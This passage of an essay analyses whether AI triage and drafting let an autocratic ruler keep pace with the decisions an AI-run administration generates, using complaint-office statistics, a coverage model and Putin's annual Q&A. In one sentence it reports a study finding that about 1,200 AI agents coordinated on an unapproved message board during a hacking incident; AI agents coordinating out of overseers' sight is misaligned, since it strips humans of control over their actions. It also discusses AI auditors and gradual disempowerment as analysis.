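Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's best early example of a successful centre is a chain of cookie shops. In the 1980s, a computer system at the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies told each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to bake, whether to call in extra staff and when to hand out free samples. Debbi Fields, the company's co-founder, said that it had "removed the decision-making process from the store level". The system now made those decisions, using rules her headquarters had approved, so Fields wasn't making them herself either. K̄ had risen enormously, but her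 own reach had hardly changed. If the rules expressed exactly what she wanted, she may not have minded, and a ruler who had ordered that widows pay half might feel the same.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also list forces that could keep decisions local. A legislature can require a human judge, and patients may insist on a human doctor. An autocrat can overrule the law, but perhaps not patients' preferences. Another obstacle to centralizing decisions is the shortage of data on rare cases. These cases matter because a ruler most needs to hear about problems like a dam leaking in a way not seen before. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect the shortage to matter less as AI improves.

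The remaining force is physical delay, which better AI can't remove. A drone in combat may have to react within milliseconds, too fast for a distant controller, let alone a human ruler. Even when there is more time, a complete picture takes longer to assemble than a partial one. *A Theory of Information Architecture for Networked Decisions* (2026) describes a trade-off in which a wider snapshot of a network at a single moment can improve coordination but is older when it arrives. If eighty provinces report on floods and the ruler's assistant waits for the slowest report, the ruler sees the whole country as it was some time ago.

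### Governors will have assistants too

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a reply to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, the economist Avi Goldfarb argues that AI could just as well push decisions away from the centre. He points out that much of the knowledge that is hard to write down sits at headquarters. In a franchise, head office knows about marketing and supply chains, while a manual already sets out the local work. If AI makes knowledge portable, the franchisee could acquire head office's skills and no longer need head office. One person with AI might also do the work of a department, and he cites an experiment in which individuals with AI matched teams without it. AI may also spread quickly. By late 2024, 40 percent of American adults under 65 were using generative AI.

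In the slides for their workshop talk, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig conceded that AI may empower the periphery as much as the centre, but pointed to emerging evidence that single AI agents outperform complicated teams of agents. This doesn't really answer Goldfarb's point about who would have the tools, because a governor could use a single strong agent as easily as a ruler could. The 2025 draft stated that powerful AI "shifts" the best place for control, while the abstract of the published chapter has the slightly more cautious "can shift".

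Goldfarb's argument means that the river province's governor also has an assistant. It can forecast floods and draft budgets that used to require the finance ministry's experts, so he needs the capital less. It can also write the request for 40 million in whatever form the ruler's assistant tends to rank highly, and rewrite it overnight if it fails. Ministries could do the same on a larger scale, so the ruler's gain depends on how much better the palace's tools are than everyone else's.

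The ruler has two advantages that a company's headquarters may lack. First, Besiroglu observed that chief executives don't have much bigger brains than their employees, whereas a centre could run planning models orders of magnitude larger than the ones that carry out the work. Second, Goldfarb's argument depends on AI spreading widely, which he says competition and regulation will decide. An autocrat can regulate without anyone's consent and reserve the best models for the palace. But a tax office with poor tools collects taxes poorly, which reduces the ruler's own revenue.

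Better tools also don't give a governor any official power. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026), a paper on workplace design, draws on research suggesting that AI can give every worker expert knowledge, but that hierarchies flatten only if someone hands over the authority to make decisions. An autocrat doesn't have to hand over any. But Stalin's ministries made most of the real decisions about supplies without being given that authority, because they knew their factories and the Politburo didn't.

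The palace's AI would threaten the advantage that governors get from local knowledge. *The Centralization of Information and Authority in the Digital Economy* (Brynjolfsson and Benzell, 2018) presents a small model of a wholesaler who depends on a shopkeeper's knowledge of local customers. At first the two bargain as equals, and each gains 3/32 of a unit after the cost of their effort. When the wholesaler gets the same knowledge from sensors and software, the total gain rises from 3/16 to 1/4, but the wholesaler takes all of it and the shopkeeper gets only enough to cover his costs. A governor whom the ruler kept on because nobody else understood the province would be in the shopkeeper's position. The ruler could replace him, or threaten to, and might get more obedience without reading any more reports.

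### What changes when the firm is a state

The minutes saved along the chain should carry over fairly well from companies to governments, since a summary saves time whoever reads it. The arithmetic of layers and the importance of N divided by K̄ should carry over fairly well too. The rest of the comparison is weaker, because a company has an outside check on its judgement. Patel thinks any system of internal planning needs such a check, and that firms get theirs from profits and losses. Dorsey and Botha rely heavily on the idea that money is an honest signal, since people may lie in surveys but not when they pay. Taxpayers have to pay whether they like the service or not, so revenue is poor evidence of whether the ruler's orders are any good, and somebody has to tell the assistant what counts as important.

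People also adapt to being watched. Human Progress argues that when decisions move to the centre, investors withdraw, consumers hoard or barter, and planners' data become unreliable. Cosmos Institute adds that every dataset reflects somebody's earlier choice of what to record. Once governors learn that the palace ranks dams by their instrument readings, some will repair the dams and others will adjust the instruments. Company staff distort numbers too, but they have less reason to lie because they rarely risk prison for reporting poor results.

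The economist Daron Acemoglu has a different worry about AI and central planning. He wrote in Project Syndicate that five million Ukrainians died in the famine of the early 1930s because Stalin used the information he had to take as much grain as he could, not because he failed to compute the right allocations. According to Gregory, grain collection was one of the two figures the Soviet leadership really controlled. So a ruler can oversee something very well and use that oversight to do terrible things, and better assistants would help with that too.

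Autocrats also have reasons to centralise beyond the one in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's condition, which covers only when central ownership produces more in total. A high α lets a café manager make a living on her own, but it lets a governor run his province without the capital and perhaps raise an army there, as Abdülhamid feared. A ruler might therefore take control well below the threshold and accept the waste to stay in power. If so, an autocratic state would centralise more than the model predicts, and parts of it would end up like the neglected cafés. Officials there might also stop trying. *From Automation to Augmentation* cites a finding that an employer who wants employees to use their judgement may avoid handing decisions to AI even when the AI is more accurate, because people who no longer make decisions have less reason to learn.

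Finally, a company whose headquarters can't keep up can sell some of its shops or drop a product, which lowers N. Rulers seldom give up provinces willingly, and they can't stop collecting taxes or guarding the border just because they have too much to review.

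## Why might AI-run administration multiply decisions faster than assistants can surface them?

A ruler who can't give up provinces has to hope that each one doesn't produce more matters to decide. On the relocation view, each province will produce more, because AI makes it easier for ministries to make decisions and for anyone to petition them. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's terms, N may then grow as fast as K̄.

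### From one ruling to a million

Suppose 100,000 widows have inherited tax debts and the ruler has ordered each of them to pay half. That one sentence fixes all 100,000 amounts. The ministry liked a flat half because its clerks had no time to study every widow's rent, savings and children. An AI system can do that at almost no cost, so the ministry proposes that each widow pay what she can afford. This may well be fairer, but the tax office now sets 100,000 separate amounts, and the ruler's instruction has changed from "half" to something like "a fair share", so the system has to work out what is fair.

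Retailers went through a similar change long before today's AI. According to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and by 1991 its software was generating a separate restocking order for each store.

When a decision takes almost no work, an office also tends to make it more often. A clerk who needs an hour for each widow might review her case every five years. Software can review it every month and change the amount when her daughter finds a job. The tax office then makes 1.2 million decisions a year about widows. If the ruler would want to settle one in a thousand of these, such as a decision about a famous general's widow, this small programme alone produces 1,200 such decisions a year. That is a tenth of what the ruler in the earlier example could decide without an assistant.

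Some decisions could speed up far more than that. Engineers might once have set a dam's gates at the start of each season. Software can reset them every minute, making 525,600 decisions a year instead of four. If the ruler sleeps for seven hours, he misses 420 of them. An assistant can summarize them by breakfast, but by then the water has gone through. The ruler can control decisions like these only by setting limits in advance.

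One AI system's decision can also prompt decisions by others. When the tax office's system raises the widow's payments, her own assistant might appeal within a minute. The tax system then has to rule on the appeal, and her bank's system might cut her credit limit. If each decision prompts 0.8 more on average, each original decision leads to a total of 5 (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 and so on). At 0.95 the total is 20, and at 1 or more it has no limit. The figure for a real government is unknown. AI systems can interact in ways that nobody planned. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on a hacking incident at OpenAI, found that about 1,200 agents had coordinated on a message board nobody had approved.

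### What has grown so far

Complaint offices are a good place to look for growth because they count the complaints they receive and publish the figures. The offices below serve democracies, but a chatbot makes it just as easy to write to an autocrat's office.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) handles complaints about how EU institutions treat personal data. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), complaints outside its powers rose from 555 in 2024 to 2,725 in 2025. Most were about companies or national authorities, and the office links the rise to automated and AI-based tools that send people to the wrong place. Complaints it could act on rose only from 108 to 133.

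Ireland's Data Protection Commission had a similar year. Its *Annual Report 2025* shows that new cases rose from 11,091 to 16,160 while concluded cases rose only from 10,510 to 11,734, so the gap grew from 581 cases to 4,426. Des Hogan, one of the commissioners, said that many of the new cases involved AI, which made the paperwork longer and more complex. According to the Irish Examiner's *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission* (2026), some people paste a chatbot's text into the complaint form along with their prompt. Of the year's new cases, 3,385 went on to the complaint-handling process, an increase of 27 percent, according to the law firm Matheson's summary, *DPC Publishes Annual Report for 2025* (2026).

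The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the EU's administration, also saw them rise steeply and believes this is partly because AI tools recommend the office to people who ask for help.

| Office | New cases, 2024 | New cases, 2025 | Change | Change in cases that got or qualified for fuller treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDPS | 663 | 2,858 | +331% | +23% (admissible complaints) |
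| Data Protection Commission | 11,091 | 16,160 | +45% | +27% (complaint handling) |
| European Ombudsman | 2,264 | 3,490 | +54% | +19% (inquiries opened) |

In all three offices, the cases that needed real work grew more slowly than the total, but they still grew by 19 to 27 percent in one year. At that pace they would double in about three to four years. The EDPS closed 79 admissible complaints in 2025, only two more than the year before, and finished the year with 180 still open.

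Nobody has worked out how much of the growth AI caused. Rosenbaum, in *Generative complaints*, obtained monthly figures from a dozen British complaints bodies and found a broad upward trend, but none of the bodies seems to have formally analysed AI's role. Rosenbaum calls the evidence circumstantial but thinks it would be surprising if AI played no part, because people do more of whatever becomes easier. People could also be more willing to complain, or have more to complain about.

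In an American federal civil case, a plaintiff without a lawyer has to write a complaint that meets demanding rules, and chatbots can now help with that. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found that such plaintiffs' share of cases, excluding prisoners' suits, had stayed near 11 percent for two decades and reached 16.8 percent in the 2025 fiscal year. The rise came in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where the main task is to tell a well-organised story, and was almost absent in patent and securities cases. They also ran an AI-text detector on a random sample of 1,600 complaints. It flagged 1 percent of those from 2023 and 18 percent of those from early 2026, with only one false positive among 800 complaints from before the chatbots. Shah and Levy don't claim to have proved that AI caused the surge, but they find the timing hard to explain without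 it.

*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson 2026), however, compares quarterly averages before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and finds that the total number of lawsuits rose by only 2.9 percent. Suits by people without lawyers rose by 54.7 percent, but suits with lawyers fell slightly. A ruler who counted lawsuits would have missed the extra work inside the cases. Shah and Levy found that by the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases generated 158 percent more filings, orders and other entries in each court during their first 180 days than the earlier average. Judges weren't finishing these cases any faster, and only Congress can create more judgeships.

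Cohen-Sasson found that complaints flagged for signs of AI drafting contained many more legal citations than the others but were dismissed more often, at 61.1 percent against 53.6 percent. A clerk could once treat a well-drafted complaint as a sign that somebody had put time or money into the case. That sign is probably less reliable now, so whoever does triage has to read further before setting a complaint aside.

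Public consultations have the same weakness. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in July 2026 that AI can write a slightly different comment for each person, which makes near-duplicates harder to spot. According to CFO Brew, a business news site, one proposed tax rule on digital assets drew more than 44,000 comments. When the air-quality agency for the Los Angeles area became suspicious of emails about one of its proposals, it contacted some of the senders. Planning Magazine reports that five replied and three of them said they had not written the emails. The agency never established whether AI had written them.

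Software teams may give the closest view of an AI-run administration, because their AI agents already do much of the work that people are supposed to approve. A programmer or an agent submits a change as a "pull request", which a colleague normally reads before it becomes part of the program. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review on AI-written code than on human-written code. But *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) reports that Duma and colleagues found no record of human review for 61.4 percent of the pull requests AI agents submitted.

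This evidence is weaker than it looks. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, studied public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They too found that people reviewed agents' pull requests less often and merged them several times faster, but the trends reversed when they analysed the data in different, equally defensible ways. They argue that AI's effect on software depends on the team's expertise and how it organises review. Still, the code figures suggest that when a reviewer is overloaded, changes may simply go through instead of forming a visible backlog.

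### One mind against a complicated system

The British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby gave a general reason in the 1950s to doubt that one person could keep up with all this case by case. His law of requisite variety concerns any regulator, whether a thermostat, a pilot or a ruler, that tries to hold something steady against disturbances. Variety means the number of different states a thing can take. Let D be the variety of the disturbances, R the variety of the regulator's responses and O the variety of the outcomes. If no single response leads to the same outcome for two different disturbances, then

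O ≥ D / R.

Suppose a dam can develop 100 faults, and each order a ruler can give fixes exactly one of them. A ruler with only 20 such orders can fix at most 20 of the faults. There will be at least five kinds of outcome, and only one of them is a sound dam. To get a sound dam every time, the ruler needs 100 different orders and must know which fault has appeared each time.

Stafford Beer, a British consultant who brought this theory into management, noted that managers always face more variety than they can match, so they have to filter what comes in and amplify what goes out. A sales report that lumps thousands of customers into four regions is a filter, and a rule that a thousand shop assistants follow is an amplifier. For an autocrat, AI triage would be the filter, and AI drafting and an AI-run administration would be the amplifiers.

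Filtering and amplifying make the numbers match, but somebody or something else supplies the variety that the ruler lacks. When the ruler orders "a fair share" and the tax system produces 100,000 different amounts, the system has supplied the detail missing from the order. Beer accepted this. In his model of a lasting organisation, each unit handles most of its own problems and alerts the level above only if it fails to solve one in time.

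Ashby's law allows a ruler to keep control by delegating, because it counts only differences that affect what the regulator wants. A ruler who cares only whether the town floods can give one order, to keep the dam standing, to a crew that can repair all 100 faults. The crew then supplies the variety of responses the law requires. A ruler who also cares which contractor does the work, what it costs and whose cellar gets wet needs to give many more orders, or to have a crew that knows those wishes too. Ashby's law therefore counts against deciding every case in person much more than against ruling through trusted agents.

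### When checking costs more than deciding

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, offer an economic theory of the shortage of human attention. They argue that the cost of automating a task falls exponentially as computing power and recorded knowledge accumulate, while the cost of verifying the result falls slowly if at all, because it depends on human time and experience. The gap between what AI agents can do and what people can afford to check, which they call the measurability gap, therefore keeps growing. They expect people who can check results to become the scarce resource that limits growth.

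Catalini and colleagues use the same idea to explain why chat, images and short pieces of code were the first AI products to catch on. People can judge them in seconds. Longer and riskier tasks take much more time to check, but competition still pushes organisations to automate them. They call the tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check the "Runaway Risk Zone".

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a building permit is worth 5 to the ministry that issues it, and an official's time to check one costs 6. Before AI, making the decision cost another 10, so the ministry rejected most applications unread. AI cuts that 10 to almost nothing. The ministry would still lose 1 on every permit it checked, but it gains 5 on every permit it issues unchecked. If one unchecked permit in ten leads to a building that does 60 worth of damage to the neighbours, the average damage is 6 a permit,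 so the country loses 1 on each one even after counting the ministry's gain.

Catalini and colleagues use the term "Trojan Horse" externality for this kind of harm, which falls on people other than those who chose to skip the checks. Companies in a market have little reason to prevent it, but an autocrat who depends on the whole country's revenue does, since the neighbours' losses eventually reduce the taxes they pay. The ruler has to find out about those losses first, though, and the ministry's own reports will show a record number of permits rather than the harm.

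There may also be fewer people able to check decisions. Officials learn to judge permits by handling simple ones for years, so a ministry that automates the simple ones stops training new officials to do this work. Meanwhile, experienced officials turn what they know into training data for the systems that replace them. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI can produce false confidence, because the checker may have the same blind spots as the system it checks.

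The paper's theory assumes that human time limits checking, and the paper recommends investing in monitoring tools, better training for checkers and insurance against AI errors, so that checking grows along with output. Some decisions are also much easier to check than to make. If a system finds a cheaper route for a road, the ruler's engineers can measure the route without repeating the search. The gap between output and checking might close for those decisions, but it would probably stay open for judgements such as what a widow can fairly afford.

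### Does the ruler's own AI offset everyone else's?

A natural reply is that the ruler will have AI too, and the best available. Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerment*, considers a similar hope for ordinary people. Gradual disempowerment is the worry that people will lose influence step by step as AI takes over their roles in the economy and government. The hope is that everyone could keep their influence if each person had an AI assistant loyal only to them.

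Kulveit thinks citizens' AI assistants would help somewhat but not enough, since companies and states would also have AI and could pay for more computing power. A citizen who sues a large company today faces better lawyers, but both sides think with human brains, and the citizen can sometimes outsmart them. A cheap model facing an expensive one would probably lose. Organisations also have more to gain from switching to AI. A company has to spread its thinking over many people, who lose information and hold one another up, and AI could remove much of that handicap, whereas a person's brain already does a good job of being that person. The company's AIs can also share information and work towards one goal, while the citizens' AIs serve thousands of people who want different things.

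Much of this doesn't apply to an autocrat, who can reserve the best models for the palace. Copies of the palace assistant all serve the same person and can easily coordinate, whereas ministers compete and may have their assistants compete too. Kulveit proposes a state committed to strengthening its citizens as the remedy, and the ruler already heads a state.

Kulveit's point about brains applies here. Ministries have always been slow, partly because officials misunderstand one another and wait for signatures, and this slowness gave rulers time to step in. When ministries run on AI, much of that delay disappears, but the ruler's brain gets no faster. Even if the palace assistant won every dispute with a ministry, the ruler would still have only 3,000 hours a year to give it. However, Kulveit's argument is a conjecture about influence rather than attention. Kulveit says it isn't clear how differences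 in AI power affect what each side can get, and that a project to test this with bargaining AIs had shrunk to almost nothing for lack of money.

### How much of the growth needs the ruler?

Defenders of the expansion view can accept every figure above but argue that most new decisions are routine. At the EDPS, 95 percent of complaints in 2025 fell outside the office's powers. The staff answered all of them, streamlined how they replied and improved the public information about what the office can do, none of which would have needed a ruler's attention. The dam's gates move 525,600 times a year, but a ruler who has set a safe water level may have no reason to review any of those movements.

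A million routine decisions can still add up to something important. A tax system might cut widows' relief by 1 percent every month. An assistant that looks at cases one by one would not flag any single cut, yet after a year the widows would have lost about 11 percent of their relief. An assistant that also tracks totals could bring the cuts to the ruler as one matter, taking five minutes of the ruler's time. The ruler's workload then depends much less on the number of decisions than on how well the assistant groups them.

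AI is well suited to grouping similar comments. If 44,000 comments on a tax rule make only 60 different arguments, an official who reads 60 summaries has seen nearly everything. CFO Brew reports that officials at the IRS, the American tax agency, are considering AI tools to help analyse comments, while its lawyers look into whether such a tool would meet the legal duty to review them. A program that looks for identical text misses slightly reworded comments, but a model that compares meanings can probably catch many of them. Rosenbaum also expects AI to help complaints offices with their extra work, but has serious doubts about its accuracy and about whether the public would accept automated decisions.

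AI systems could also settle matters before they reach the ruler. If the transport ministry and the army both want the same bridge on the same day, their systems can find another day in seconds. This saves the ruler's time, but some of the matters settled this way would be ones the ruler wanted to hear argued. Stalin complained about his associates settling matters without him.

An autocrat can also forbid automation and order the tax office to review widows once a year, at one rate for all. The 1.2 million decisions would go back to being a single decision, and the widows would pay half again.

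Officials have every reason to evade such an order. A tired clerk can ask a chatbot what to do with a file and sign the answer, and the ruler will see a human signature. A ban on AI in ministries also doesn't stop the public from using it to write to them. Charging for petitions might not deter people, since lawsuits by Americans without lawyers rose despite the $405 fee to sue in federal court.

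A ban also does more harm in some areas than in others. A ruler who wants to keep control of tax relief can probably let clerks handle it slowly, since widows can wait a year for a review. In air defence, drones leave no time for anyone to sign off on decisions, so a ban could lose the ruler whole cities.

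## When can assistance keep pace with the number of decisions?

Some officials would get around a ban on AI in the ministries, so a ruler who wants to keep control needs assistants that can handle the growing number of decisions. A small model with invented numbers shows when they could. N and K, which described firms in the earlier model, here describe a state and its one ruler.

- N is the yearly decision volume. It starts at 1,000,000.
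- q is the share of those decisions that matter to the ruler. It is 0.1 percent, or 1,000 a year.
- s is the share of these important matters that triage catches. It is 95 percent, and the other 5 percent are misses.
- f is the false-alarm rate, the share of unimportant matters that triage passes up anyway. It is 0.2 percent.
- K is the number of matters the ruler can consider in a year. It is 3,000, or one for each working hour.

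Triage catches 950 of the 1,000 important matters. It also flags 0.2 percent of the other 999,000, which adds 1,998 false alarms. The number of matters that land in the ruler's tray, F, is therefore

F = [sq + f(1 − q)]N = 950 + 1,998 = 2,948.

The ruler has time for all of them, so coverage is 95 percent. If F is larger than K, and the ruler takes matters from the tray in no particular order, the ruler gets through only the fraction K/F of them. In general,

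coverage = s × (the smaller of 1 and K/F).

### Ten times as many decisions

If AI in the ministries raises N to 10 million and nothing else changes, there are 10,000 important matters, and triage flags 29,480 matters in total. The ruler still has time for only 3,000 of those, so coverage falls to 9.7 percent.

The ruler might not notice the change, because about one in three matters in the tray is still important and the ruler now decides 967 important matters a year, 17 more than before. But some 9,000 other important matters now go elsewhere.

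| Situation | Important matters | Flagged (F) | Ruler's capacity (K) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 2,948 | 3,000 | 95% |
| N tenfold | 10,000 | 29,480 | 3,000 | 9.7% |
| N tenfold, perfect triage | 10,000 | 10,000 | 3,000 | 30% |
| N tenfold, K tripled | 10,000 | 29,480 | 9,000 | 29% |
| N tenfold, perfect triage and K tripled | 10,000 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 90% |
| N tenfold, important matters unchanged | 1,000 | 20,948 | 3,000 | 13.6% |
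| The same, with f cut tenfold | 1,000 | 2,950 | 3,000 | 95% |

Perfect triage would raise coverage only to 30 percent, because the ruler can't consider more than 3,000 of the 10,000 important matters. If good drafting tripled K instead, coverage would be about 29 percent, still more than two thirds below where it started. Even with both improvements, coverage would end slightly below its starting level.

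Governments face the same limit when they try to find the people who most need help. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, show that if an office can screen fewer people than are in need, even perfect predictions can reach only a share of them equal to capacity divided by need. They also tested an imperfect model on German jobseekers. Screening the tenth of jobseekers it ranked most at risk found 28 percent of those who stayed unemployed for more than a year, and screening a quarter found 56 percent. They conclude that once predictions are moderately good, a little more screening capacity usually finds more of the neediest than a little more accuracy does, especially where capacity is scarce. An employment office can add capacity by hiring caseworkers. A ruler can't expand his own attention this way, because hiring people to decide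 for him means delegating again.

### More decisions, but no more important ones

Suppose instead that all nine million new decisions are routine, so that N grows tenfold while 1,000 matters remain important. Coverage still falls to about 13.6 percent, because triage now mixes the 950 important matters it catches with almost 20,000 false alarms. Only one matter in 22 in the tray is important, so this time the ruler would certainly notice.

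This problem has a cure. If f also falls tenfold, to 0.02 percent, coverage returns to 95 percent.

Computer security has had this difficulty for decades. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day, with perhaps two break-ins and one officer to respond to alarms. For two thirds of its alarms to be real, even a detector that caught every break-in could flag only about one harmless record in 100,000. Axelsson expected faster computers to produce more records without a matching rise in break-ins, so the false-alarm rate would have to keep falling. He also thought an officer who got mostly false alarms would learn to ignore them all, even with enough time to check each one.

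### How good is AI triage?

The starting values of 95 percent and 0.2 percent are demanding. In *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance* (Fagerberg, Sallander and colleagues, 2026), four models sorted 790 abstracts for a medical review. Given 100 at a time, they caught 95 to 100 percent of the relevant ones and wrongly included 2 to 7 percent of the rest. A false-alarm rate of 2 percent on a million decisions would wrongly send 20,000 of them to the ruler.

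AI can read everything cheaply. In *Using large language models to directly screen electronic databases* (Tran, Grana Possamai and colleagues, 2025), a small model found all 210 clinical trials among 6,377 records for about a twentieth of a cent per record. At that price, a state could screen 10 million short matters for about $5,000. But the model also flagged 870 records that weren't trials, and a person has to go through those. In *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026), triage caught 96.6 percent of an AI system's misdiagnoses, but only by sending half of all cases to clinicians.

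The best triage for a ruler may not be the one that misses the fewest threats. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 1,247 security alerts, 225 of which came from real attack activity. The simplest agent missed 40.4 percent of those 225, and its scores imply one false alarm. A three-agent design, in which one agent proposes a verdict, a second challenges it and a third decides, missed 3.1 percent and raised about 12 false alarms.

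The elaborate design is plainly better for a security team. But 18 percent of the alerts in those tests were attacks, while only one decision in a thousand matters in the model. With the elaborate design's error rates, a ruler with a million decisions and time for 3,000 would have about 12,700 matters in the tray and a coverage of 23 percent. With the simple agent's error rates, the tray would hold about 1,600 matters and coverage would be 60 percent. The 60 percent is rough because the simple agent raised only one false alarm in the tests, too few to pin down a rate, but its coverage could well be the higher of the two. When important matters are rare, false alarms can reduce a ruler's coverage more than misses do.

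Cutting false alarms usually means missing more of what matters. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a model closed about 90 percent of the false alarms it received, but also between a third and a half of the alerts that contained evidence of an attack. In the case where only routine decisions multiply, even such a crude filter would raise coverage from 13.6 percent to between 48 and 63 percent, though the ruler would never hear of the matters it discarded.

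Ruling out misses has the opposite drawback of escalating many harmless cases. In *REFINE*, Chen, Long and Wang (2026) revised an agent's instructions using past alerts from a large company until it missed no threats among them. On later alerts, it still missed no threats in three of four categories, but in two of those three it escalated more than half of the harmless alerts. In the fourth category, it caught only 81 percent of the threats.

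Most of these tests used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones probably do better. One weakness that Tsegai and colleagues found may be harder to fix, because it comes from the records as much as from the model. When an agent's searches returned nothing, four of their five basic approaches dismissed at least 88 percent of real attacks. A ruler's assistant could likewise dismiss a real problem, such as a leaking dam, if a governor kept it out of the files.

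### What each view needs

Coverage holds up only while K is at least as large as F, that is, while

K ≥ [sq + f(1 − q)]N.

The expansion view therefore holds as N grows only if the number of important matters, qN, stays within the ruler's capacity and the false-alarm rate falls about as fast as N rises. Better software can plausibly reduce false alarms that quickly, but the number of important matters depends mostly on what the ruler cares about and what the new decisions are.

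The relocation view holds as long as the number of important matters, qN, grows faster than the number the ruler can consider, K. Even perfect triage then can't raise coverage above K/(qN), and once qN is more than twice K, more than half of the important matters are settled without the ruler.

The two sides therefore disagree most about whether q falls as N rises. Serious cases at the complaint offices grew by 19 to 27 percent in a year, much more slowly than the totals, which gives some support to each side.

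At that pace of growth, a single improvement does not last long. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito 2026) models offices such as patent offices and courts, where anyone can submit documents and human reviewers are responsible for the result. If the work grows by 30 percent a year, doubling the reviewers' capacity postpones overload by only 2.6 years. By the same arithmetic, an assistant that triples K postpones a ruler's overload by about four years. The fifteenfold gain in the dam example, which left the ruler only the choice to make, would postpone it by about ten. Halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time left, and overload never comes if capacity grows as fast as the work.

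Naito assumes these growth rates, and the growth might not continue. A country has a limited number of dams and generals' widows, so the number of matters a ruler cares about could level off while routine decisions keep increasing. An assistant that gets steadily better at triage could then keep up indefinitely.

Rulers can also cope by setting rules that settle whole classes of cases, and by inspecting a random sample of the decisions they would otherwise never see.

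### An assistant can always fill the day

So far the ruler has chosen matters at random when there were too many to read. An assistant can do better by ranking all the matters and sending the ruler the top 3,000. If 2,500 of those are important, then with the same amount of reading, coverage in the case with 10,000 important matters rises from 9.7 to 25 percent.

*Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (Arslan, 2026) simulates AI agents that assign hospital beds and an AI auditor that checks their decisions for bias. When the auditor had time to check everything, it reviewed every biased decision. When it was limited to one check per step, it reviewed only 65.6 percent of them, although it judged the ones it saw about as well as before. Checking the riskiest decisions first, instead of in order of arrival, raised the figure to 91.7 percent with the same capacity. The simulation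 produced only a few dozen biased decisions in these conditions, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

Ranking also hides the shortfall from the ruler. The ruler sees 3,000 well-chosen matters a day whether the state makes a million decisions or a billion, and can't tell how many equally important ones were left out.

The ranking rule then largely determines which matters the ruler decides. If the assistant ranks by money, the governor's request for 40 million comes well ahead of the townspeople's letters about wet cellars. If it ranks by danger to life, those letters may come ahead of an arms contract worth twenty times the governor's request. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft has argued that AI agents should refer only higher-impact or uncertain actions to human reviewers. Impact and uncertainty can produce very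 different lists, since a system may be sure about an enormous decision and unsure about a tiny one. Whoever sets the rule has more influence over how the ruler spends the year than most ministers do, and a later section considers who sets it.

### What the model leaves out

The model assumes each false alarm takes the ruler a full hour, but people can often dismiss a trivial paper quickly. If a false alarm took a fifth as long as an important matter, coverage would rise from 13.6 to about 58 percent with 1,000 important matters, but only from 9.7 to 21 percent with 10,000.

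The model also treats decisions as separate. One order about river levels may settle fifty requests from towns downstream, so coverage may be better than the model suggests. Links between decisions can also make triage harder. In a second test by Tsegai and colleagues, the elaborate design missed one attack because its search returned only the alert and not the sweep of similar requests around it. An assistant that judges the letters about wet cellars one at a time could make the same mistake.

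Urgency is missing too. With 29,480 matters flagged each year and time for 3,000, a ruler who took them in order of arrival would have a backlog of 26,480 after one year, and the newest matter would wait almost nine years. If that matter were urgent, such as a flood, someone else would have to deal with it or it would go unaddressed.

Finally, the model assumes that a matter is either important or not on the day it arrives. Chen and colleagues point out that the standard shifts, since a threat that needed attention last month may be harmless once the company has blocked its source. Matters can also become important later, which is worse for a ruler. A letter about a damp cellar may seem trivial in March and turn out in May to have been the first sign that the dam was failing. No assistant could have been sure of that in March, and a count in April of the important matters that triage had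 missed would leave the letter out.

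## What do rulers who already use AI assistants get from them?

Since 2024 an AI system has sorted real petitions to Russia's ruler, Vladimir Putin. Once a year he spends an afternoon on live television answering questions from the public, in a programme that is also his year-end press conference. Millions of people send in questions and appeals, and many of the appeals resemble the widow's letter, with complaints about benefits, roads or a doctor who is never available. Russia has courts, a parliament and elections, but in practice none of them can overrule Putin, so he is close enough to an autocrat for the comparison.

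Nearly every figure on how well this works comes from the Kremlin, from Sberbank, the state-controlled bank that built the AI system GigaChat, or from the People's Front, the Putin-founded movement that hosts the call centre and follows up the complaints. All three want the programme to look successful, but readers can still check some of their claims with arithmetic.

### Three million questions and one afternoon

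According to TASS's *Putin's 2025 Q&A receives over three million questions, second-most ever* (2025), people sent in a record 3.25 million questions in 2015, just over 2.5 million in 2024 and just over 3 million in 2025. The record came nine years before the programme began using GigaChat, so Russians evidently didn't need AI to send questions in such numbers. In 2024, GigaChat's first year on the programme, they sent fewer than the 2.8 million of 2023.

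The 2025 broadcast lasted 4 hours and 27 minutes, according to Vedomosti's *Итоги года с Владимиром Путиным* (2026). At one question a minute, Putin could have answered 267, or about one in 11,000. The real share must be smaller, because answers take longer and reporters ask questions too. If answers averaged three minutes and half went to reporters, about 45 members of the public got one, or one in 67,000.

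The number of questions rose by about a fifth between 2024 and 2025, so unless Putin also answered about a fifth more, the share he answered fell. The broadcast measures how many petitioners he can deal with in person, and an assistant that reads the questions faster doesn't give him more time to answer them. The broadcast is a poor measure of how much he decides in a year, because he settles most matters off air, in meetings and on paper.

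### What GigaChat took over

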